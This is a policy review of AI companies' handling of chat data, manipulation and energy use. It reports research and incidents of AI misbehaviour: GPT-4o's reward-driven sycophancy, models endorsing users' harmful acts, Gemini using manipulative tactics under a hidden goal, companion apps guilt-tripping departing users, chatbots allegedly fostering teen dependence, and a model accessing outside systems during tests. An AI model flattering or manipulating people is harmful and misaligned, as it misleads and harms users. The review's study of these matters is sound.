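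Anthropic publishes enough about its data practices to trace what happens to a single conversation. Suppose someone with a free Claude account describes a lump in her neck and asks what it could be. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the chat stays in her history until she deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from its systems within 30 days. If she has left the training setting on, Anthropic may keep a copy for up to five years, with identifying details removed, for use in training. Deleting the chat or switching the setting off keeps the chat out of future training, but Anthropic doesn't remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained on it. If she had used an incognito chat, Anthropic would not have trained on it.

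Two small events would change this. If she clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data connected with her feedback for five years. If an automated safety system flags the conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. According to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, her training opt-out would not cover the chat in either case.

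All five providers that Christakis compared also reserve the ability to let people read consumer chats for safety, quality, enforcement or support. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the conversations are anonymised, though some sensitive details may remain.

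More than a year before the leak, King and colleagues found that OpenAI's policies mentioned human review and advised users not to type in anything they wouldn't want others to see. But Gemini is the only chatbot in Christakis's comparison with a prominent warning on the screen where people type. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, pointed out that Europe's highest court had made the company collecting the data responsible for informing users. A sentence in one of six documents may be legally sufficient, but few users will have read it. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

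### Anthropic's change of policy

Until 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on users' chats unless they opted in, reported the material themselves, or had a conversation flagged for safety review. *Opt-out required*, from heise online, noted that this policy had set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

Anthropic reversed the promise on August 28, 2025. It announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it, and would keep that data for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users got a pop-up with the training switch already on, and had to choose by October 8, extended from September 28, to keep using Claude. Business, government and education customers kept their old terms.

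Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. King and colleagues call it a switch from opt-in to opt-out, which is a better description because most people keep the default. Still, users are more likely to notice a pop-up that everyone has to answer than a quiet edit to a privacy policy.

Anthropic justified collecting more data partly by pointing to its content restrictions. It first told users that participants would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". It then said that their data would also help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning.

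The argument is partly sound. Training on harmful chats that its filters missed would help Anthropic improve the filters, and its old policy didn't allow this. But the old policy already let it train its safety systems on flagged chats, including harmless ones flagged by mistake. Anthropic could also have asked for permission to train only safety classifiers. The wider permission makes more sense as a way to get better models, which Anthropic openly said was one of its aims.

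Anthropic made its original promise voluntarily, and nobody could hold it to that promise for future chats. Its current commitments not to sell data or put ads in Claude, which it repeated in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* in July 2026, are also voluntary.

### Chats and advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, and people who object can buy a more expensive plan or, on the Free plan, accept fewer messages a day.

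OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and the ads that user has responded to before. Christakis reports that personalisation was on by default in the US test. On August 31, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a different version, in which OpenAI uses only the current topic, general location and type of device until the user agrees to more. OpenAI opened its self-service ad sales in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa the same day, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The timing suggests that European consent rules may have contributed to the more cautious default.

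OpenAI doesn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see the chats. OpenAI describes this as keeping conversations private, but it still uses them itself to decide which ads to show.

For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) bought two ads warning ChatGPT users that people might read their chats, and aimed them at users asking about privacy. The ad system also let advertisers upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. A list must have at least 25,000 entries to be used for targeting, which prevents anyone from singling out one person. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the files after processing, usually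 within 24 hours.

As Cox says, this is fairly standard in the advertising business, apart from the use of prompts. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI first stated explicitly in a US privacy policy dated April 30 that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners. OpenAI did therefore disclose the arrangement, but few ChatGPT users will open the policy.

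Meta has used conversations with its AI to target ads since December 16, 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells a rival chatbot, but a working group of Japan's communications ministry has since also found that Meta uses adults' exchanges with Meta AI for ads, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). The finding comes from the group's yearly check on how Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta and TikTok handle user information. The check published in November 2026 was the first to include questions about AI in advertising.

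Meta also announced in June 2026 that it would use people's activity on other companies' apps and websites to personalise its chatbot's answers. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that users can switch off the personalisation but not the data collection.

Not every company has put ads in its chatbot. Claude has no ads, and Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign to publicize this. Early in 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said there were no plans for ads in Gemini. Anthropic's campaign is some evidence against the idea that companies seek credit only for refusals, because the company paid to advertise its restraint over data. Keeping a chatbot free of ads also removes one incentive to hold users' attention.

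### Choice, law and lawsuits

The companies have therefore done a fair amount about data, but not always voluntarily. Google and OpenAI appear to have chosen on their own to offer temporary chats, which they keep for days or weeks and don't train on. Microsoft also appears to have chosen to remove personal details, and Anthropic to build Clio, a tool in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that staff can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. The companies also gave businesses stronger terms without a specific legal order, but businesses negotiate and can take their money elsewhere.

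A public backlash also led OpenAI to withdraw an option that let search engines index ChatGPT conversations shared through a link. King and colleagues found that Amazon, too, made shared Nova chats available to search engines, with the user's name removed.

Much of the disclosure is required by law. California requires companies to publish what data they collect and to let residents see, correct and delete it, and AB 2013 and the EU summary extend disclosure to training data. The Bartz payment resulted from a lawsuit. But lawsuits can also work against privacy. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force until September.

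None of these laws or cases has stopped companies from training on consumer chats by default in the United States. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in, and want companies to filter personal details out of chats whatever the user chooses. Companies that require consent would lose data they value, which probably explains why Anthropic stopped requiring it. Christakis is milder about the industry as a whole, and says his findings show opacity, not abuse. The two studies give more support to the claim that companies set weak defaults and explain their practices poorly than to the claim that they neglect data completely.

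### When safety requires more data

Companies need data to enforce content restrictions, though critics tend to treat data as an issue that the restrictions draw attention away from. A classifier has to scan every message, and investigators looking for a fraud ring have to compare messages from many accounts. King and colleagues found that safety investigations were one of the main reasons companies gave for keeping some chats indefinitely.

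Anthropic's newest models show the conflict between customer privacy and detecting misuse. Some business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage with Fable 5, ending this arrangement for that model, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and that espionage or extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record would miss both.

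This is a good reason, and Anthropic has limited the intrusion. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in particular circumstances, such as when a safety system flags something, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. Some customers can also hold their own encryption keys and inspect the access records. For other customers, the protection depends largely on Anthropic keeping its word. Businesses that refuse the new terms can keep zero retention on other models.

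The longer retention periods for flagged chats date back to at least May 2024, when Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, part of a safety statement to the British government, already gave two years for the text and seven for the scores. Anthropic applies the same periods to business customers. A company has to keep some record of earlier offences to recognise repeat offenders, and a score reveals much less than a conversation. Still, seven years is a long time to keep an automated estimate that someone may have broken the rules.

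False alarms can therefore harm users' privacy as well as inconvenience them. A filter can block a request without marking it as a breach of the usage policy, so people whose health questions set off Fable 5's early biology filter did not necessarily have their chats kept for longer. But if a system wrongly marks a chat as a breach, Anthropic may keep an innocent person's medical question for two years. More precise filters would help address concerns about both over-refusal and data collection.

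Protecting children creates a similar difficulty, because a company has to find out who is a child. OpenAI predicts users' ages, and Anthropic has stated in its policy since July 2026 that it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. ConductAtlas reports that some of these identity checks involve a template of the user's face. King and colleagues criticised companies for training on teenagers' chats and noted that Anthropic did not check ages, but a company can't check ages without collecting more information about everyone it checks.

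Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health and similar matters. A company would not train on them or use them for ads, would delete them quickly, and would let staff read them only in exceptional cases that auditors could examine. Christakis would allow narrow exceptions for safety, which the company would have to define beforehand. Apple already processes some AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see or keep the data. A filter could check each message in a sealed conversation, but detecting an attack spread over hundreds of messages would require keeping some record of them. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers don't have to share their conversations with its developer, but the developer then can't see whether they misuse the model.

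## Do AI companies leave manipulation unaddressed?

Critics who accuse AI companies of neglecting manipulation worry about different things. Some fear that chatbots will argue people into political views. Others object to flattery, or to apps that make it hard to leave. A company can work hard on one of these problems and ignore another.

*Persuasion* covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the harmful kind. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and leaves them to judge, while manipulation gets around their judgement, for example by playing on fear or guilt, or by misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, manipulation wrongs the person even when it fails, and may do further damage when it works.

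Sycophancy can occur without any attempt to change someone's mind. A flattering chatbot often makes people surer of the opinion they already had. Design that prolongs use acts on behaviour, and a chatbot that begs someone not to log off may not change any of their opinions. Sycophancy, design that prolongs use and manipulation overlap, since flattery can bring people back and begging someone to stay is often manipulative.

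### Why refusals catch so little of this

A classifier can recognise a request for help making a nerve agent, so the chatbot can refuse it. But when someone asks whether she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding, there is nothing to refuse, and "you did what was right for you" may even be good advice. If she comes back every evening for a month with a new grievance and gets the same kind of answer, the chatbot may be helping her to lose her family, even though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single reply.

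*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can check a claim about geography against the facts, but have no such standard for checking an AI's statement that someone behaved well. Political persuasion is similarly hard to check, because a one-sided conversation can consist entirely of ordinary claims.

Restrictions work better when the user is doing the manipulating. OpenAI forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, and its investigators look for influence operations. These measures mainly protect the public from ChatGPT's users and do much less to protect users from manipulation by ChatGPT.

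### How OpenAI trained a model to flatter

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened:

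1. After the usual training on ideal responses, the model writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals score them. They measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
2. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users.
3. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. Together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

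An example with invented numbers shows how training can favor flattery even if nobody wants a flattering model. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering reply scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher when *w* is above one third.

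OpenAI called this an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was simpler. It said the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it decided to release the update.

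This account directly supports part of the complaint, because it shows that OpenAI had stricter procedures for the dangers that refusals address than for the way its model treated ordinary people. OpenAI wrote that the safety tests which could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. It also admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the severe risks it tracked.

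It is harder to argue that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, because the company withdrew an update within days even though it had done well with users, and then published an embarrassing explanation. Still, a business that depends on returning users has little reason to be suspicious of positive feedback.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

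When the models clearly endorsed or rejected a harmful or dishonest action, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they also endorsed it 47% of the time. A typical model gave a clear reply to only about 1,400 of 6,560 statements, so the models endorsed far less than 47% of the full set. But some of the actions were illegal, and models that companies train to refuse help with fraud should endorse fewer of them.

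Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would consider them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, the flattered group rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the other group and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The gaps were larger in the imagined disputes.

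Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason in the paper's 2025 preprint. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view, which an adviser can do without saying anything false.

The experiments compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may have come from the more critical one persuading people to apologise. Flattered participants trusted the chatbot more and said they were more willing to use it again, but a single conversation is too short to create the "dependence" in the title. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, which matters because a company that trains on such ratings will get a more flattering chatbot, as OpenAI did.

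### Chatbots with orders to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured how far a chatbot can move people's opinions when instructed to. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 general-purpose models, some of which the researchers trained further to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation.

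The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 percentage points, and xAI's Grok-3 by about nine. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments with personal information, the method many people expect AI to use, added less than half a percentage point on average.

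But when the March GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because when the researchers told a model to invent information, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues define presenting good evidence as rational persuasion and misrepresenting facts to get around someone's judgement as manipulation, but a listener would have trouble telling the two apart.

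The comparison between two versions of GPT-4o matters most for judging the companies. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would raise persuasiveness by less, about 3.2 points. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. An update can evidently make a chatbot much more persuasive without the company announcing it.

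These experiments don't show that chatbots are changing voters' minds on this scale, because the participants were paid and the models had been instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments. They also found a limit to what the large companies can prevent. They took a small Llama model that anyone can download, had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

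*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated manipulation from fair argument more carefully than the rest of this work did. They tested their own company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read information cards slanted towards one side of a question. The others talked to Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal: to win support for or against a policy, to steer an investment towards one of two funds, or to promote one of two invented food supplements. They told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive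 the other half.

The researchers then used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. A model with a goal can therefore use these tactics without being told to. The 8.8% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because most people's chatbots aren't secretly instructed to persuade them.

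On policy and finance, people who talked to Gemini were more likely to change their views than those who read the cards. Instructing Gemini to manipulate people made no significant difference on policy, and in finance it helped only to strengthen views that people already held or were neutral about. On health, Gemini was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences without those instructions, but better at reversing preferences with them. How often the model used manipulative tactics was therefore a poor guide to how well it influenced people, so a company that measures the danger by scanning transcripts for those tactics could misjudge it.

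The results from India differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests only on Americans could badly misjudge how its model affects people elsewhere.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

These experiments all used general-purpose models. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested what six such apps do when a user tries to leave.

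In three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between about 12% and 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest. To test the apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user 200 times for each app. Each time, it exchanged four messages with a companion, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but the real apps were replying to a simulated user.

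Two of the researchers sorted the replies. PolyBuzz answered with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average for the five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to need the user, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

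The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4, then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell, but not by as much.

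The paper reports that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, though this amounted to only an extra minute and a half. The reasons people stayed are more troubling than the time they lost. They were curious or replied in anger, and the researchers found no sign that they were enjoying themselves. Three quarters of those who sent another message said again that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, including some whose chatbot had just pretended to grab them by the arm.

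De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build these tactics in to keep customers. Companies do have that incentive, but the audit can't establish that they acted on it. Character.ai hosts millions of user-created characters, and a language model trained on enough melodrama may produce a clingy farewell without being instructed to. The tactics can also backfire. In the final experiment, they made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. A company that tests its product could find these replies as easily as the three researchers did, whatever the cause.

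The study deliberately excluded general assistants, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way when people leave. It would be unfair to hold OpenAI or Google responsible for how PolyBuzz responds when users say goodbye, but companion apps are part of the industry that the complaint is about.

### Manipulation in the safety frameworks

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the severe risks for which it tests its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, such as a disaster that kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI judged that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for marking where content came from. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said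 it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is measurable, as Hackenburg and colleagues were showing at the time. It meets the severity and immediacy criteria less clearly, because even a large shift in public opinion doesn't kill thousands of people at once. OpenAI's reasoning is therefore consistent, but its definition of severity excludes from the start any harm that is small for each user, even if it affects several hundred million of them.

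Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks it wants to understand better before setting firm limits. OpenAI did include nuclear and radiological risks in that category, along with models that deliberately underperform in tests.

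Ten days after dropping persuasion, OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o. The first decision probably didn't cause the second, because a test of whether a model can argue someone out of an opinion wouldn't necessarily detect that it agrees with everything they say. In both cases, OpenAI reserved its strictest procedures for catastrophic risks.

Google moved in the opposite direction that September. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Before releasing such a model, Google has to review whether it has reduced the danger to a manageable level. A representative told Axios that the company had developed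 new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods in detail, so Google has done more than write a policy, although Google DeepMind (2026) still called the capability level "exploratory".

European rules also push companies to address manipulation. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Companies that sign the code agree to assess all four.

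The code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published plans, though in a weak form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the code and a California law, lists the same four risks and sets out tiers of increasing danger for all of them except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This makes more sense for influence operations, which investigators can spot by comparing accounts, than for a model's own persuasiveness, which Hackenburg and Akbulut both measured in advance.

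Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It was doing so because an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during cybersecurity tests, a problem that has little to do with persuasion.

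From the critics' point of view, Google's and OpenAI's definitions are too narrow because they mostly cover someone using a model to influence many other people. A chatbot that tells a lonely man every night that his friends don't deserve him would fall far below Google's threshold, and OpenAI's definition refers to influence operations and election interference.

Companies deal with that kind of harm, if at all, in their ordinary tests of model behaviour. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported that OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In early measurements on real ChatGPT traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.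 Anthropic has also reported on sycophancy in its system cards, using one AI model to hold long test conversations with Claude and another to grade them.

These tests are a real change from April 2025, when OpenAI's release process included none. But each company decides for itself what counts as sycophancy and how much is acceptable, and a large percentage drop in sycophancy doesn't show how much remains.

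### Does a caring personality make attachment worse?

Maeda and Buening argue that safety work may strengthen the attachment it should guard against. If so, some of these improvements would look less welcome. Companies train chatbots to be patient, supportive and kind to people in distress, and someone who feels understood may confide in the chatbot more, trust it more and turn to it before turning to other people.

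OpenAI has conceded part of this. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, the company said that ChatGPT's personality deeply affects how much people trust it, and that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. De Freitas and colleagues describe a harsher example. When Replika removed erotic role-play, the content restriction hurt the users who were most attached to the product, and they reported something like grief.

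The experiments support the argument less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the endorsement, whichever tone the reply used. They conclude that making chatbots sound less friendly is unlikely to help. However, participants read only one reply about an imaginary dispute, so the experiments can't show how warmth affects people over months.

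Flourish also doesn't fit the argument well, because it is a supportive companion that never tried to stop users from leaving. It is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. The business model may therefore matter more than the warmth, though one app is weak evidence. Earlier research by De Freitas found that AI companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard, so a colder chatbot would have drawbacks too.

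The GPT-4o episode doesn't fit the argument well either. OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a reward for users' approval, and said that its main training signal had been holding the flattery in check. The safety work in that case was too weak rather than too caring. A better test would randomly assign people to warmer or cooler versions of the same model and follow them for several months. AI companies could run this test more easily than anyone else because they already compare versions of their chatbots on live users.

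### The private lawsuits

Lawsuits describe the long relationships with chatbots that these experiments leave out, though a complaint gives only one side. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.ai over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a fictional character, that it had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the company had designed Character.ai to hold children's attention. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and several others, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations were true.

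Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family, and gave him information about methods of suicide. They blame design choices that they say were meant to foster dependence, including making the model express empathy and readily agree with users. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he bypassed its safeguards, violating the terms of use.

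Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still become the only one a teenager confides in. OpenAI acknowledged in the month the lawsuit was filed that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Seven more private suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. Four concerned suicides, and the plaintiffs in the other three said that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or caused other psychological harm. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. If internal documents confirm this, they would be evidence of what the company knew, which outside experiments can't provide. State attorneys general have since sued as well.

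Some of the firmest measures came only after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character.ai stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.ai's ban limits minors' relationships with the characters, which refusing individual requests does not, but it leaves the product unchanged for adults.

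## Do AI companies leave energy and water use unaddressed?

A company can publish how much electricity and water its AI uses, reduce those amounts, and pay the costs that its demand creates for other people. The complaint that companies neglect energy could be right about some of these actions but not others. Google publishes detailed environmental reports, yet its electricity use rose by 37% in 2025. Anthropic was one of the ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy or water in the transparency index, but in February 2026 it promised to cover the increases in local electricity prices that its data centres cause.

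### Disclosure

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) sorted 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025 by what their developers had disclosed. Disclosure was direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, even as an estimate. It was indirect if the developer published the computing power used in training, or released the model itself, so that outsiders could make an estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had neither. The researchers link the decline to the commercial models that followed ChatGPT.

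In May 2025, 84% of the text passing through a service called OpenRouter went to models with no environmental disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to models with direct disclosure. Of the 20 most-used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure.

OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. It doesn't handle use of the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, or of models people run on their own computers, so 84% isn't the share for all language-model use. The true share could well have been higher, since the most popular chatbots ran on closed models. The sample also measures text rather than energy, and it covers a single month, just before OpenAI and Google published figures for the energy a prompt uses.

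Before OpenAI published its own figure, many journalists relied on a guess. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 53 gave 3 watt-hours (Wh) per request or ten times the energy of a Google search. They traced these claims to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Hennessy was talking about cost, not energy, and had no connection with OpenAI, but a researcher combined his remark with Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search. OpenAI's own figure was about a ninth of the guess. If OpenAI kept quiet to protect its reputation, it miscalculated, at least for ordinary prompts.

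### The energy and water behind one prompt

Three companies published environmental figures in the summer of 2025. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote an essay about the future, *The Gentle Singularity*, that gives the energy and water use of an "average" query in a parenthesis and doesn't explain either number. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reported a life-cycle analysis, which counts effects from the manufacture of the hardware onwards. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the most detailed account of electricity, based on measurements of the machines that serve the Gemini app.

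| | OpenAI | Google | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Average" ChatGPT query | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | 400-token reply from the Le Chat assistant |
| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Water | 0.3 ml | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Greenhouse gases | Not given | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Idle machines | Not stated | Included | Not stated |
| Cooling | Not stated | Included | Included |
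| Making the hardware | Not stated | In the emissions only | Included |
| Training | Not stated | Excluded | In a separate total |
| Water used to generate electricity | Not stated | Excluded | Not stated |

Google's 0.24 Wh consists of 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for surges, and 0.02 for cooling and other building loads. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres. Google could have published only the lower figure and pointed out that earlier studies had used similar methods, so it deserves some credit for publishing the higher one.

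Google's water and carbon figures are more flattering. For water, Google multiplied the electricity its computers use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, its data centres' average on-site consumption. This leaves out the water that power stations consume. For carbon, Google used a "market-based" rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives it credit for the clean power it buys. The rate for the grids that supply its data centres was 345 grams. At that rate, the electricity for a median prompt would emit about 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide instead of 0.02.

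Mistral used grid rates and counted server manufacturing, so the 170-fold gap in water use doesn't show that Gemini is 170 times more water-efficient than Le Chat. Mistral's announcement doesn't break the 45 ml down into cooling, electricity and manufacturing.

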